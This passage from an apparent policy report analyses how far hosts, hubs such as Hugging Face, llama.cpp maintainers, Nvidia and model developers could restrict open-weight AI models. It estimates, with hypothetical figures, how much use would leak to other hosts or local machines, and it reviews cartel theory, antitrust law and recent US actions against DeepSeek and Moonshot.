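leakage = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *s*

No study measures either number for a refusal, so the ranges below are judgements based on the indirect evidence.

The low case for *s* starts from the finding that local models could handle at most about 11% of hosted tokens, nearly all of them from people's own requests. If a tenth of that use moved, *s* would be about 1%. In the high case, all 11% moves to personal machines and customers move a quarter of the rest to servers they rent or own, so *s* is 33%.

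The range for *h* depends on which hosts take part in the restriction:

| Who restricts the use | Share that moves to another host (*h*) | Share of the rest that moves to users' own or rented machines (*s*) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 70–99% | 1–33% | 70–99% |
| All US hosts | 20–80% | 1–33% | 21–87% |
| All hosts | 0% | 1–33% | 1–33% |

If one host acts alone, almost all of its router customers could move to another host, some of them automatically. The price evidence suggests that about half would leave if the price doubled, so many more should leave if the host refused to serve them. The low figure allows for customers who depend on a model that only this host offers, or on a specialised version that they can't move. Such customers may matter a great deal, since Fireworks says that nearly all of its traffic goes to specialised models.

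If all US hosts refused to serve a model, users could still turn to many foreign hosts. Chinese developers' own services carried nearly half of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026. But some companies wouldn't send their data to a foreign host, because of security rules or distrust. Individuals have fewer such constraints, so leakage for them is probably nearer the top of the range.

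The all-hosts range assumes an ordinary mix of hosted use, most of which comes from agents and needs large models. Leakage could be far higher if hosts restricted a task that a laptop model does well, such as writing phishing emails. If 80% of the people affected had a suitable machine and half of those were willing to install Ollama, 40% of the people affected would continue. For a task that needs a very large model, leakage would depend on how many users could rent or buy a server.

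## Which suppliers do hosts and local users both depend on?

Hosts and people who run models themselves both usually get the weights from Hugging Face and mostly run them on Nvidia chips. Personal machines also rely heavily on one program, llama.cpp, whose core developers have worked for Hugging Face since February 2026. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. These suppliers could make future models harder to get or run, but they have almost no power over files people already have.

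### Hugging Face and its buyer

Hugging Face began in 2016 as a consumer chatbot. According to Lee and colleagues, it changed course when its open-source software for working with models became more popular than the chatbot, and it now earns money from enterprise contracts and managed hosting. This makes it a host as well as a hub. Fortune (2026) reports that its paid hosting runs on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says the hub has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and that its customers and visitors include more than 200,000 companies.

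Until 2026, no single company controlled Hugging Face. Its $235 million funding round in 2023 included competitors such as Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm. It also reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it didn't want one dominant investor. Lee and colleagues concluded that Hugging Face's power depends on being neutral enough for rivals to share it, but they finished collecting their data before the company agreed to sell itself to Nvidia.

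The price of Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face is $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to staff who stay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of December 4, the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

Nvidia has promised that developers will remain free to choose their models, clouds, hosts and chips. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these promises, traces three to Nvidia's securities filing: the platform stays open, anyone can keep uploading and downloading, and other companies' chips stay supported. The fourth, that nobody will need Nvidia's computing to use the hub, comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned in November over his personal conduct and the board reinstated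 him within two weeks, so a promise that rests on him alone may be less secure than the others.

Nvidia could keep all four promises and still favour its own chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports the objection that Nvidia could make models on the hub run fastest on its hardware. Fortune (2026) adds that developers might design models for Nvidia's chips if that made the models easiest to launch on the hub. Rival chipmakers, which use the hub to test and distribute their own work, may also trust the hub less.

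The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people in a late-October Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The department routinely questions companies about proposed mergers, so the inquiry is weak evidence that it will try to block this one. The Indian Express expects European authorities to look at the purchase too, but none seems to have announced a review.

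Nvidia seems unlikely to remove popular models from the hub by choice, because open-weight models create demand for its chips beyond the few largest laboratories. Huang also wrote a public letter in 2026 urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on them. A law could still make Nvidia remove models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that the Trump administration supports American open-weight models but is weighing tougher action against Chinese ones. Nvidia's filing lists changing AI regulation among the risks to the merger, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*.

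### What a hub can take down

The owner of a hub could refuse to list a new model, remove an existing model's page, or require users to prove their identity before downloading a model. Removing a page would also break any program that downloads the weights from the hub every time it starts, including programs on a company's servers if the company never stored its own copy. The hub therefore has some indirect power over models that people run without a host.

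Removing a model's weights from download would not affect hosts and laptop users who already have them. Qwen3.5-4B was downloaded 2.4 million times in its first 30 days. If one in a hundred of those downloads left a lasting copy, 24,000 copies would survive a removal on day 31.

Those copies are easy to pass on. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (15 GB) takes 20 minutes to send over a 100-megabit connection and fits on a cheap memory stick. The 465 GB version of GLM-5.2 takes a little over ten hours. Developers can also publish on several sites. Alibaba's ModelScope is the main alternative in China, and its copies would stay up if Hugging Face, Hugging Face's owner or an American regulator had a model removed from Hugging Face.

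To remove a model, the hub would also have to find the modified versions, because removing only the developer's own page would leave them in place. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, describes a growing group of intermediaries who compress, retrain or repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any original developer.

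A 2024 paper by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale treats hubs as possible points of access for regulators. Gorwa and Veale argue that a hub could fill this role fairly and proportionately with outside help analysing models. A model is both a piece of content and a tool with many uses, so a hub can't tell from the model's files alone whether people will use it to do harm. The approach works best before release, when few copies exist.

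### The program beneath Ollama and LM Studio

The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors. Meta's own code was written for Nvidia graphics cards, and a sufficiently powerful one then cost $1,599 or more. Llama.cpp loads a model's weights, manages the memory and does the arithmetic that produces each token. Ollama and LM Studio both run models through llama.cpp. Ollama adds a catalogue from which users can download models with one command, and LM Studio adds a desktop interface.

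Lee and colleagues studied the 7,681 code contributions that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the contributions by the files changed and inferred each contributor's employer from core team membership, email address or public profile. The share from individual contributors fell from about 65% in the earliest quarters to about 30% by 2026, as the shares from companies and the core team grew. Individuals may still be contributing at least as much as before, because the total has grown. The employer labels are uncertain, since people change jobs and many profiles are incomplete.

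In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became full-time employees of Hugging Face. They had set up a company in 2023 with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, but Lee and colleagues argue that this money paid for a start, not for permanent maintenance. The code remains open under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and republish it. If Nvidia's purchase goes through, the people who decide what enters the main version will work for a subsidiary of the largest chip supplier.

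Running a model locally frees the user from a cloud company, but somebody else still decides which models are easy to find, which formats work and which new releases get support first. The study uses the term "capture" for this concern. Hugging Face contributed the script that converts weights from its hub into llama.cpp's format, and the feature that downloads models directly from the hub. Users can still choose another source, but most of them probably keep the default.

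Model developers made only 6.7% of the contributions that concern their own models, and a typical developer made none. The core team made 34.4%, and people with no known employer made 30.2%. When a model with a new design comes out, laptop users may therefore have to wait until a few maintainers or volunteers have time for it.

The core team's employer could use this position to delay or refuse support for a new model design, drop support for a rival's chips, or direct downloads to a different catalogue. It could not disable the copies of llama.cpp already on people's machines, which would keep running every model they support now. Those copies would also run most retrained versions of these models, because retraining changes the weights but not the design. Refusing support would therefore hinder a new kind of model more than a modified Llama or Qwen.

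### Could users fork it?

The standard answer to capture is that users can fork open code, copying it and developing the copy separately. In the study, a typical model family needed five accepted contributions and the most demanding needed 32, so a few competent volunteers could probably add to a fork one popular model that the main project had refused.

Keeping up with the whole project would be much harder, because it averaged about 210 accepted contributions a month and supports 17 kinds of hardware interface. A typical interface took 40 contributions, and Nvidia's took about 800. A full replacement would need paid staff, the same need that led the original team to Hugging Face. However, a fork doesn't have to support everything. If Ollama or LM Studio adopted one, their users would get it in an ordinary update.

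The threat of a fork protects better against an open refusal than against gradual change. For example, llama.cpp can use graphics chips from different companies through a standard called Vulkan. Nvidia once contributed almost nothing to llama.cpp's Vulkan code, but by 2026 it was making about half of the contributions. One of them added a feature that only Nvidia's chips support, and another contributor promptly asked whether there could be a version for all chips. Other chips still worked after the change, so nobody had a strong reason to fork the project over it.

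Lee and colleagues propose requiring developers of large open models to supply conversion scripts and tested code for at least one system other than Nvidia's. They also want public funding to maintain programs like llama.cpp. Both measures would reduce dependence on Hugging Face and Nvidia. They would also make new models easier to run at home, so more use would escape any restriction that hosts adopt.

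### Chips and rented machines

Nvidia takes 80–90% of the revenue from AI chips for data centres, AMD about 7% and Intel 1.5%, according to figures from Silicon Analysts that Lee and colleagues cite. Local machines use a wider range of chips. The table gives the accepted contributions to llama.cpp for each chipmaker's hardware, and that hardware's share of downloads from the project's page.

| Chipmaker | Contributions for its hardware | Share of downloads |
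|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 800 | 24.3% |
| Apple | About 420 | 8.7% |
| Intel | About 280 | 4.5% |
| Huawei | About 130 | 6.3% |
| AMD | Fewer than 130 | 5.5% |
| Qualcomm | Fewer than 130 | 0.5% |

Nvidia accounts for about half of the llama.cpp downloads that can be matched to a chipmaker. The counts probably miss most people who get llama.cpp as part of Ollama or LM Studio, so they are only a rough guide to which chips people own. Even so, laptop users have realistic alternatives to Nvidia, and Apple's chips are already common. Most hosts would find it harder to switch because their software and existing machines are built around Nvidia's chips.

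*Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) records competition inquiries in the US, UK, EU, France, South Korea and China. American officials were concerned that Nvidia penalised customers who also bought from its rivals and gave better supply and prices to those who didn't. Nvidia acknowledged sending chips first to the customers it expected to use them soonest. It could in principle use the same discretion against a host that served a model it disliked, but there is no sign that it has.

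Nvidia also has financial ties to the companies that rent out its chips. The French authority objected to its investments in neoclouds, which are cloud providers that specialise in AI. Some neoclouds run models for customers, and others rent machines to companies that do. Nvidia now seems to be more selective. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that it will not give financial support to every neocloud, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s Vision for the New Nvidia*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had reportedly grown concerned that major customers were planning to use other chips.

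Nvidia has also committed over $100 billion to data centres and cloud capacity for itself over the next five years, increasingly to train open models, according to BolNews' *Nvidia unveils space-based AI data center, new open-weight models*. Fortune suggested that Hugging Face could help it sell capacity it doesn't need. Nvidia is already one of the larger hosts of open models on OpenRouter. The purchase would give it a second hosting business and the hub from which its competitors download models.

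Nvidia has no role in the requests that run on its chips after it sells them. If it stopped supplying a host, the host could keep using the chips it had, since even old ones can run models profitably. A ban on sales would therefore limit growth first and reduce existing use only as machines wore out.

A cloud provider that rents machines to a host could apply pressure faster, by closing the host's account and interrupting service to all of the host's customers at once. The host could then copy the weights to another supplier's machines, if it found one with enough free capacity.

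### The developers behind the models

Hosts and local users both depend on the companies that publish model weights. Longpre and colleagues measured how concentrated downloads are among these developers, using weekly counts for 851,000 Hugging Face models from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face, where four of the nine researchers work, gave them more precise records than the public ones.

They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For most comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM's tests repeatedly downloaded a small Meta model called OPT-125M.

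Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. The paper appears to give a 2021 HHI of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. These figures are probably swapped, because grouping developers by country can only raise the index. An HHI of 0.3 for developers would still count as highly concentrated under the merger guidelines.

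Concentration then fell sharply. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, brought in many hobbyists and online groups. The share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to over 50%, even with downloads of modified models credited to the original developer. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, these accounts had the most downloads:

| Account | Share of downloads | What it mainly publishes |
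|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% | Other developers' models, repackaged for local use |
| DeepSeek | 9.6% | Its own language models |
| Comfy | 5.4% | Files for image and video generation |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4.6% | Its own language models |

The four-firm share is 36%, and the HHI is about 0.05, based on the ten largest accounts and allowing for the rest. These figures understate dependence on a few developers because lmstudio-community repackages models and doesn't train them. If half of its downloads were Qwen models, for example, Alibaba's share would rise from 4.6% to 12.8%.

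Language models alone are more concentrated among the top developers. In Lambert and Brand's data, the most downloaded model in each of seven size classes came from Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Llama and Qwen were also the most common families on the exposed Ollama machines. Other developers' models also get substantial use, and those from Xiaomi, Z.AI and Moonshot all became important on routers during 2026. Nvidia says it has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, more than anyone else.

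The leading developers are also in different countries. Of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, 17.1% went to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American ones, while most of the rest went to individuals and online groups without a clear nationality. llama.cpp includes 36 model designs from Chinese companies, twice as many as from the large American technology companies. If American developers agreed to stop publishing weights, many of the most used models would be unaffected.

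Any developer can keep its next model closed, publish the weights months late, or release only a small version, but this wouldn't affect its earlier models. If Alibaba and DeepSeek both stopped publishing weights, hosts and laptop users would keep the models they have, which would gradually fall behind the closed ones. People who wanted the newest Qwen or DeepSeek model would have to use a service run by its developer or a partner, and that service could refuse their requests.

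## Could the hosts act together, and how much usage would that affect?

Hosts probably couldn't agree voluntarily to stop serving a popular open-weight model. There are too many of them, each gains customers when another refuses, and competition law limits what they can promise each other. A legal duty to stop would remove some of these obstacles, but its effect would still depend on the size of the model. Under the hypothetical values used below, if every large host in the United States and China restricted a model, that would stop about 65% of its use if it had a trillion parameters and 13% if it had 10 billion.

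### When companies manage to act together

Economists have studied joint action mostly through cartels, groups of companies that agree to sell less or charge more. Cartels are easier to form when there are few companies, each can see what the others do, newcomers can't enter cheaply, and the members want similar things.

Selten (1973), in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, worked out how few companies a market must have for them to act together. In his model, identical companies sell the same product, and the price falls as they sell more. Each company decides whether to join cartel talks without knowing what the others will do. Those that join can agree on binding limits to their sales, so the model leaves out cheating. Every company then chooses how much to sell.

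The units are set so that the largest possible joint profit is 1/4. If all *n* companies join, each earns 1/(4*n*). If one stays out, it can sell more while the others hold back, and it earns 1/16. Joining therefore pays at least as well as staying out only if

1/(4*n*) ≥ 1/16, which means *n* ≤ 4

With five companies, a member of a full cartel would earn 0.05 and an outsider 0.0625. Selten finds that a cartel is certain to form with two to four companies, but the chance is 22% with five and about 1% or less with six or more. When a cartel forms among five companies, it usually has four members, and the outsider earns twice as much as each member.

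Laboratory experiments in which participants play companies suggest an even lower limit on how many companies can cooperate. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) compared markets of different sizes. Pairs held back output more than groups of four did, according to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, which reviews the results. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth later ran markets for 1,200 rounds, pairs slowly learned to cooperate, but no group of four did so permanently. On average, the groups of four sold more than theory predicts for companies that simply compete.

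Talking changes this result. *Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* compared markets of two, four and six companies, with and without written messages. Without messages, pairs cooperated more easily than larger groups, but when participants could write to each other, the number of companies made no significant difference. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) studied a different type of market, where companies set prices, and found that talking raised profits for every group size, and most for medium-sized groups. Price announcements are much less effective than conversation. In *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, non-binding announcements helped companies coordinate only when there were two of them and they were alike.

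A published usage policy is an announcement of this kind, so matching policies would probably not hold among many hosts. Private talks between half a dozen hosts might work better, but competition law is strictest about private talks. The cartel results also likely overstate how well hosts would cooperate, because cartel members earn more by selling less, whereas a host that refuses a model loses revenue and usually gains only a better reputation.

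A restriction doesn't need every host, though. Economists also model a dominant group that faces a fringe of small competitors, each selling as much as it profitably can at the going price. The group's own price elasticity, ignoring the minus sign, is

group's elasticity = (*e* + (1 − *s*) × *f*) / *s*

where *s* is the group's market share, *e* is the percentage fall in total demand when the price rises by 1%, and *f* is the percentage rise in the fringe's sales. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and *f* is 2, both hypothetical. A group with 88% of the market would lose about 8% of its sales by raising its price 10%, and a group with 43% would lose about 38%. These are the two very different estimates of the four largest hosts' share, one including Fireworks' and Together AI's claimed volumes and one for OpenRouter alone.

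A refusal is more drastic than a price rise, and its effect depends mostly on how much capacity the other hosts have. If the group has 88% of the market, the other hosts would have to handle more than eight times their current traffic to take over all of the group's. If the group has 43%, they would have to handle about three quarters more than they do now.

### Do hosts meet the conditions?

Hosting is spread across many firms, at least outside China. On OpenRouter, the 19 largest hosts together served about 90% of open-model tokens on August 26, 2026, far more hosts than Selten's limit of four. The 88% estimate, which would put the market within that limit, overstates concentration. In China, three clouds sold 93% of the tokens that went through public clouds in early 2025. Even if open-weight use is less concentrated than that, joint action looks easier there.

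Hosts can see part of what their competitors do, because anyone can read a host's catalogue and OpenRouter publishes token counts by host. Li and colleagues found that list prices for many models cluster around the developer's official price, so a host that undercut the rest would stand out. A host that kept serving a dropped model under private contracts or another name would be harder to detect. Li and colleagues cite a statistical test for which model an API is running, which researchers developed because hosts may compress or retrain the model they advertise.

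Starting to host a small model is cheap, but hosting the largest ones is harder. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 hosts for some open models. Graham and Xu report in *Kimi's Tightrope* that Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 TB. Holding them in memory takes at least 20 of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips, before counting the memory needed for users' conversations. That excludes hobbyists, but a company that already rents out GPUs could start quickly if it had spare chips. Spare chips can be scarce, and Moonshot, K3's developer, had to pause new sign-ups when demand surged at launch.

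Hosts differ most in their interests. A developer such as DeepSeek or Xiaomi would be refusing to sell its own model. Specialised hosts such as Novita sell little besides open models, while Google and Microsoft also sell closed models and might keep customers who gave up an open one. Chinese hosts answer to a different government. Hosts do share an interest in refusing a few kinds of request, such as those for child sexual abuse material, which OpenRouter already screens for. They are far more likely to agree to block uses that nearly everyone condemns than to drop a popular model.

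### How much use would a joint restriction stop?

The share of use that a restriction stops is

usage stopped = *c* × (1 − *L*)

where *c* is the share of all use of the model, hosted or not, that the participating hosts handle, and *L* is leakage, again *h* + (1 − *h*) × *s*. As before, *h* covers moves to other hosts and *s* covers moves to machines the users own or rent. (This *s* is not the market share in the fringe model.)

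The table covers three groups of hosts and two model sizes, assuming that the hosts stop serving the model altogether. All values of *c*, *h* and *s* are hypothetical.

| Who restricts | Model | *c* | *h* | *s* | Leakage | Usage stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four US clouds | 1 trillion parameters | 25% | 80% | 10% | 82% | 4.5% |
| Ten largest hosts outside China | 1 trillion parameters | 60% | 50% | 10% | 55% | 27% |
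| All large hosts in the US and China | 1 trillion parameters | 85% | 15% | 10% | 24% | 65% |
| Four US clouds | 10 billion parameters | 15% | 90% | 60% | 96% | 0.6% |
| Ten largest hosts outside China | 10 billion parameters | 35% | 70% | 60% | 88% | 4% |
| All large hosts in the US and China | 10 billion parameters | 55% | 40% | 60% | 76% | 13% |

The four clouds are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Their share of use is the least certain value, because none of them publishes how much open-weight use it handles. If they handled half of the trillion-parameter model's use, the restriction would still stop only 9% of it, because most customers could switch to another host.

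A 60% share for the ten largest hosts outside China is plausible but unproven. Chinese developers' own services carried about 47% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in August, leaving at most 53% for all other hosts. But Fireworks and Together AI claim large volumes outside OpenRouter. The 85% figure for all large hosts allows for some use on private servers. If 15% of the large hosts' use moved to the remaining small hosts, the small hosts' traffic would more than double, which they might manage only if they could get enough chips.

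Laptops and modest servers can run the 10-billion-parameter model, so its users depend less on hosts and can leave them more easily. The 60% for *s* is higher than the 40% in the earlier phishing example because companies can also run such a model on their own or rented servers.

A restriction also moves some use to places where no host can see it. For every request it stops, *s* / (1 − *s*) requests move to the users' own or rented machines. With the large model, one request moves for every nine stopped, and with the small model, one and a half move for each one stopped. In the last row, 13% of use stops and 20% moves. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the hosts were learning from the traffic they lost. A host that keeps no data and never checks requests loses little information when those requests move.

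Hosts also can't stop more use than they handle. Hosts that handle 60% of use can stop half of all use only if leakage is 17% or less.

### What hosts have done so far

Hosts have rushed to offer popular new models. DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. Microsoft added it to Azure AI Foundry on January 29, and Amazon offered it on its cloud the next day. That same week, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had improperly taken data from OpenAI, Microsoft's close partner. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that the company barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app. Microsoft still hosted the model, and could argue that a copy on its own servers sends no data to China.

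The large clouds remained interested in Kimi K3 despite stronger political pressure. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on the outputs of another model, Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). About a month later, China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot was negotiating with all three clouds to host K3 and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. The talks were at an early stage, so they show only that the clouds were willing to consider offering the model.

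Individual hosts sometimes remove a model. In November 2025 Google took its own open-weight Gemma models out of AI Studio, a website for trying models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an allegation about her. Google kept Gemma available through its API, and people could still download the weights. There seems to be no public account of several hosts jointly dropping an open-weight model.

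Governments have acted more often, but so far they have not ordered hosts in general to drop an open-weight model. The closest US measure is an order on DeepSeek that the homeland security secretary signed on July 24, 2026, under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, according to The Insider's *США запретили федеральным ведомствам пользоваться китайским ИИ DeepSeek из-за угрозы нацбезопасности*. The government published the order in October. It requires civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, and it also covers outside services built with DeepSeek's models.

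Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reports that one stated concern was that DeepSeek's servers are in China. Running a DeepSeek model on an American host avoids that concern, but the ban may still cover services built on the model. Hosts can keep selling it to customers the ban doesn't cover, so the direct effect is probably small. However, a software company with federal customers may now avoid DeepSeek in all its products for simplicity.

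Broader restrictions remain possible. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays an Axios report that parts of the Trump administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that K3 had revived the effort. US companies that use the models because they are cheap have a reason to resist a ban. A ban could affect a large share of usage, since Chinese models processed about 61% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

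The same article describes how much simpler it is to cut off a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Anthropic had to suspend access, and most foreign users of Fable 5 were without it until July 1. A similar order for an open-weight model would have to reach every host, and it would not affect copies on users' own machines.

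### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is a group boycott. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Supreme Court treated such a boycott as illegal without considering the reasons for it. The Court narrowed that approach in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), mainly to boycotts by companies with market power or control over something their competitors need. In other cases, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Small hosts would therefore have more legal room than large ones to refuse service together, but their refusal would have less effect.

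A safety motive would not be a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding prevented dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. Hosts that wanted to drop models made by distillation would face an even closer precedent, *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress manufacturers had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and the Court held that even wrongful copying would not justify a boycott.

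Agreeing to ban a model is legally riskier for hosts than agreeing to ban a particular use. If Google and Microsoft agreed to drop Kimi K3, they would shut out a developer whose product competes with closed models they sell. An agreement to refuse to help anyone make a pathogen would harm no legitimate competitor, and a court would probably view it much more favourably. No court seems to have ruled on either kind of agreement among AI hosts.

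Some approaches are legally safer. Each host may decide independently what to serve, even if others make the same decision. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Companies may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all. But if hosts tell each other their plans, their independent decisions could be treated as evidence of an agreement, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

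European Union law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. An agreement can be exempt if it brings economic or technical benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. The members would have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions.

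The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also accept some agreements meant only to ensure that companies respect precise prohibitions in binding international treaties. Hosts that jointly refused to help with biological weapons might cite the Biological Weapons Convention, though nobody seems to have tested that argument. They couldn't use the same argument to defend a general ban on powerful open-weight models.

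### What a legal duty on hosts would change

If a law required every host to refuse a model or a use, the hosts would not need an agreement, and competition law would be much less of an obstacle. It would also change what a host gains by staying out. Without a duty, the host that keeps serving a model picks up its competitors' customers, as the outsider does in Selten's model. With one, it also risks a penalty. A host that cares only about money will comply if

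*q* × *F* > *m*

where *q* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the penalty and *m* is the profit from continuing. For example, if a host earns $5 million a year from a model and has a 10% chance of being caught in that year, the penalty has to exceed $50 million. A duty not to offer a certain model would be fairly easy to enforce, because inspectors can check catalogues and send test requests. A duty to refuse a type of request would be harder, since an inspector would need to test many phrasings and the host might keep no records.

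Suppliers and their customers can respond quickly to a change in the law. Since November 19, 2026, data centres outside the United States that use advanced American chips have needed a US licence to sell large amounts of computing to Chinese-controlled customers. Existing services have 90 days to obtain one. The week the rule took effect, The Information reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026). Moonshot hasn't publicly confirmed the deal.

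The rule limits computing power rather than models. According to *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), it applies to amounts equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. A customer could run the 465 GB version of GLM-5.2 on eight H100s, about 1% of that. Most private servers are therefore far below the threshold, but the rule could limit how much traffic Chinese developers can handle on foreign machines, making them less able to take over customers from American hosts.

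A single chip supplier can impose a common limit on competing customers without any agreement among them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* relays a report that Nvidia told data centres to give Chinese companies no more than 49% of their capacity.

Licences can also give governments a way to restrict hosting. Kimi K3's licence requires any company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign an agreement with Moonshot before selling the model as a service. Graham and Xu point out that nearly every cloud that resells models exceeds that threshold, and that Moonshot's new source of revenue also brings a new risk of US restrictions. If the United States prohibited companies from dealing with Moonshot, American hosts couldn't lawfully sign, though businesses could still run K3 for their own use without an agreement. Similar sanctions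 on Z.AI would not have the same effect, because GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence and hosts need no agreement.

The most effective case in the table, a restriction by large hosts in both countries, would need cooperation between Washington and Beijing. Boston 25 News reports recent progress, including a US proposal that the two countries notify each other of security incidents, but they disagree about much else. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States revoke the DeepSeek order and use the two countries' AI dialogue. The two governments could more plausibly agree on a narrow duty, for example on biological weapons, than on a joint ban on either country's models.

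### Are hosts a workable lever?

The best argument for relying on hosts is that the most capable open-weight models need servers. China Money Network reports that analysts expect most companies to struggle to run Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters themselves, which makes the large clouds its likely distributors. Hosts could apply the record-keeping and customer checks that Heim and colleagues propose for companies that rent out computing power. Business customers also want contracts, security reviews and support when a service fails. Many would give up a restricted model rather than send their data to an unknown host.

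Routers add a second point of control. OpenRouter could delist a model and cut its users off from every host of that model at once. But OpenRouter handles at most about an eighth of hosted open-weight tokens, and its users could open accounts with the hosts directly. Delisting would mostly affect people who rely on automatic switching and are unwilling to change their software.

Critics reply that hosting is too easy to enter for coordination to work, since a new company can download the weights and offer nominally the same product within days. This objection is strong for small models. It is weaker for the largest ones, because a newcomer needs scarce chips and a business that has to test a new host might take weeks to move. Even then, these obstacles delay customers more than they prevent them from switching.

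Chinese hosts already serve a large share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, and an American legal duty wouldn't bind them. Limited access to chips may slow their growth. Even so, restrictions by American hosts alone would mostly affect companies that won't send data abroad, and these are probably not the users the restrictions are meant to stop.

Local use accounts for roughly 1% of open-weight tokens on the middle estimate, so it does little to weaken a restriction on a large model today. It matters more as capabilities move to smaller machines, so a restriction by hosts can limit access only temporarily. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports its technology editor's view that you "can’t stop software at the border" and should strengthen your own defences. Restrictions can give defenders time to do that, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers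 can find them with locally run models.

A poorly targeted restriction could slow defenders down, as commercial filters did to Hugging Face's security team. If hosts of open-weight models also had to refuse attack logs, a smaller firm without its own GPUs would have nowhere to send its logs after a break-in, while an attacker with a rented server could continue. A duty on hosts would need an exception for defenders, and hosts would have to verify who qualified.
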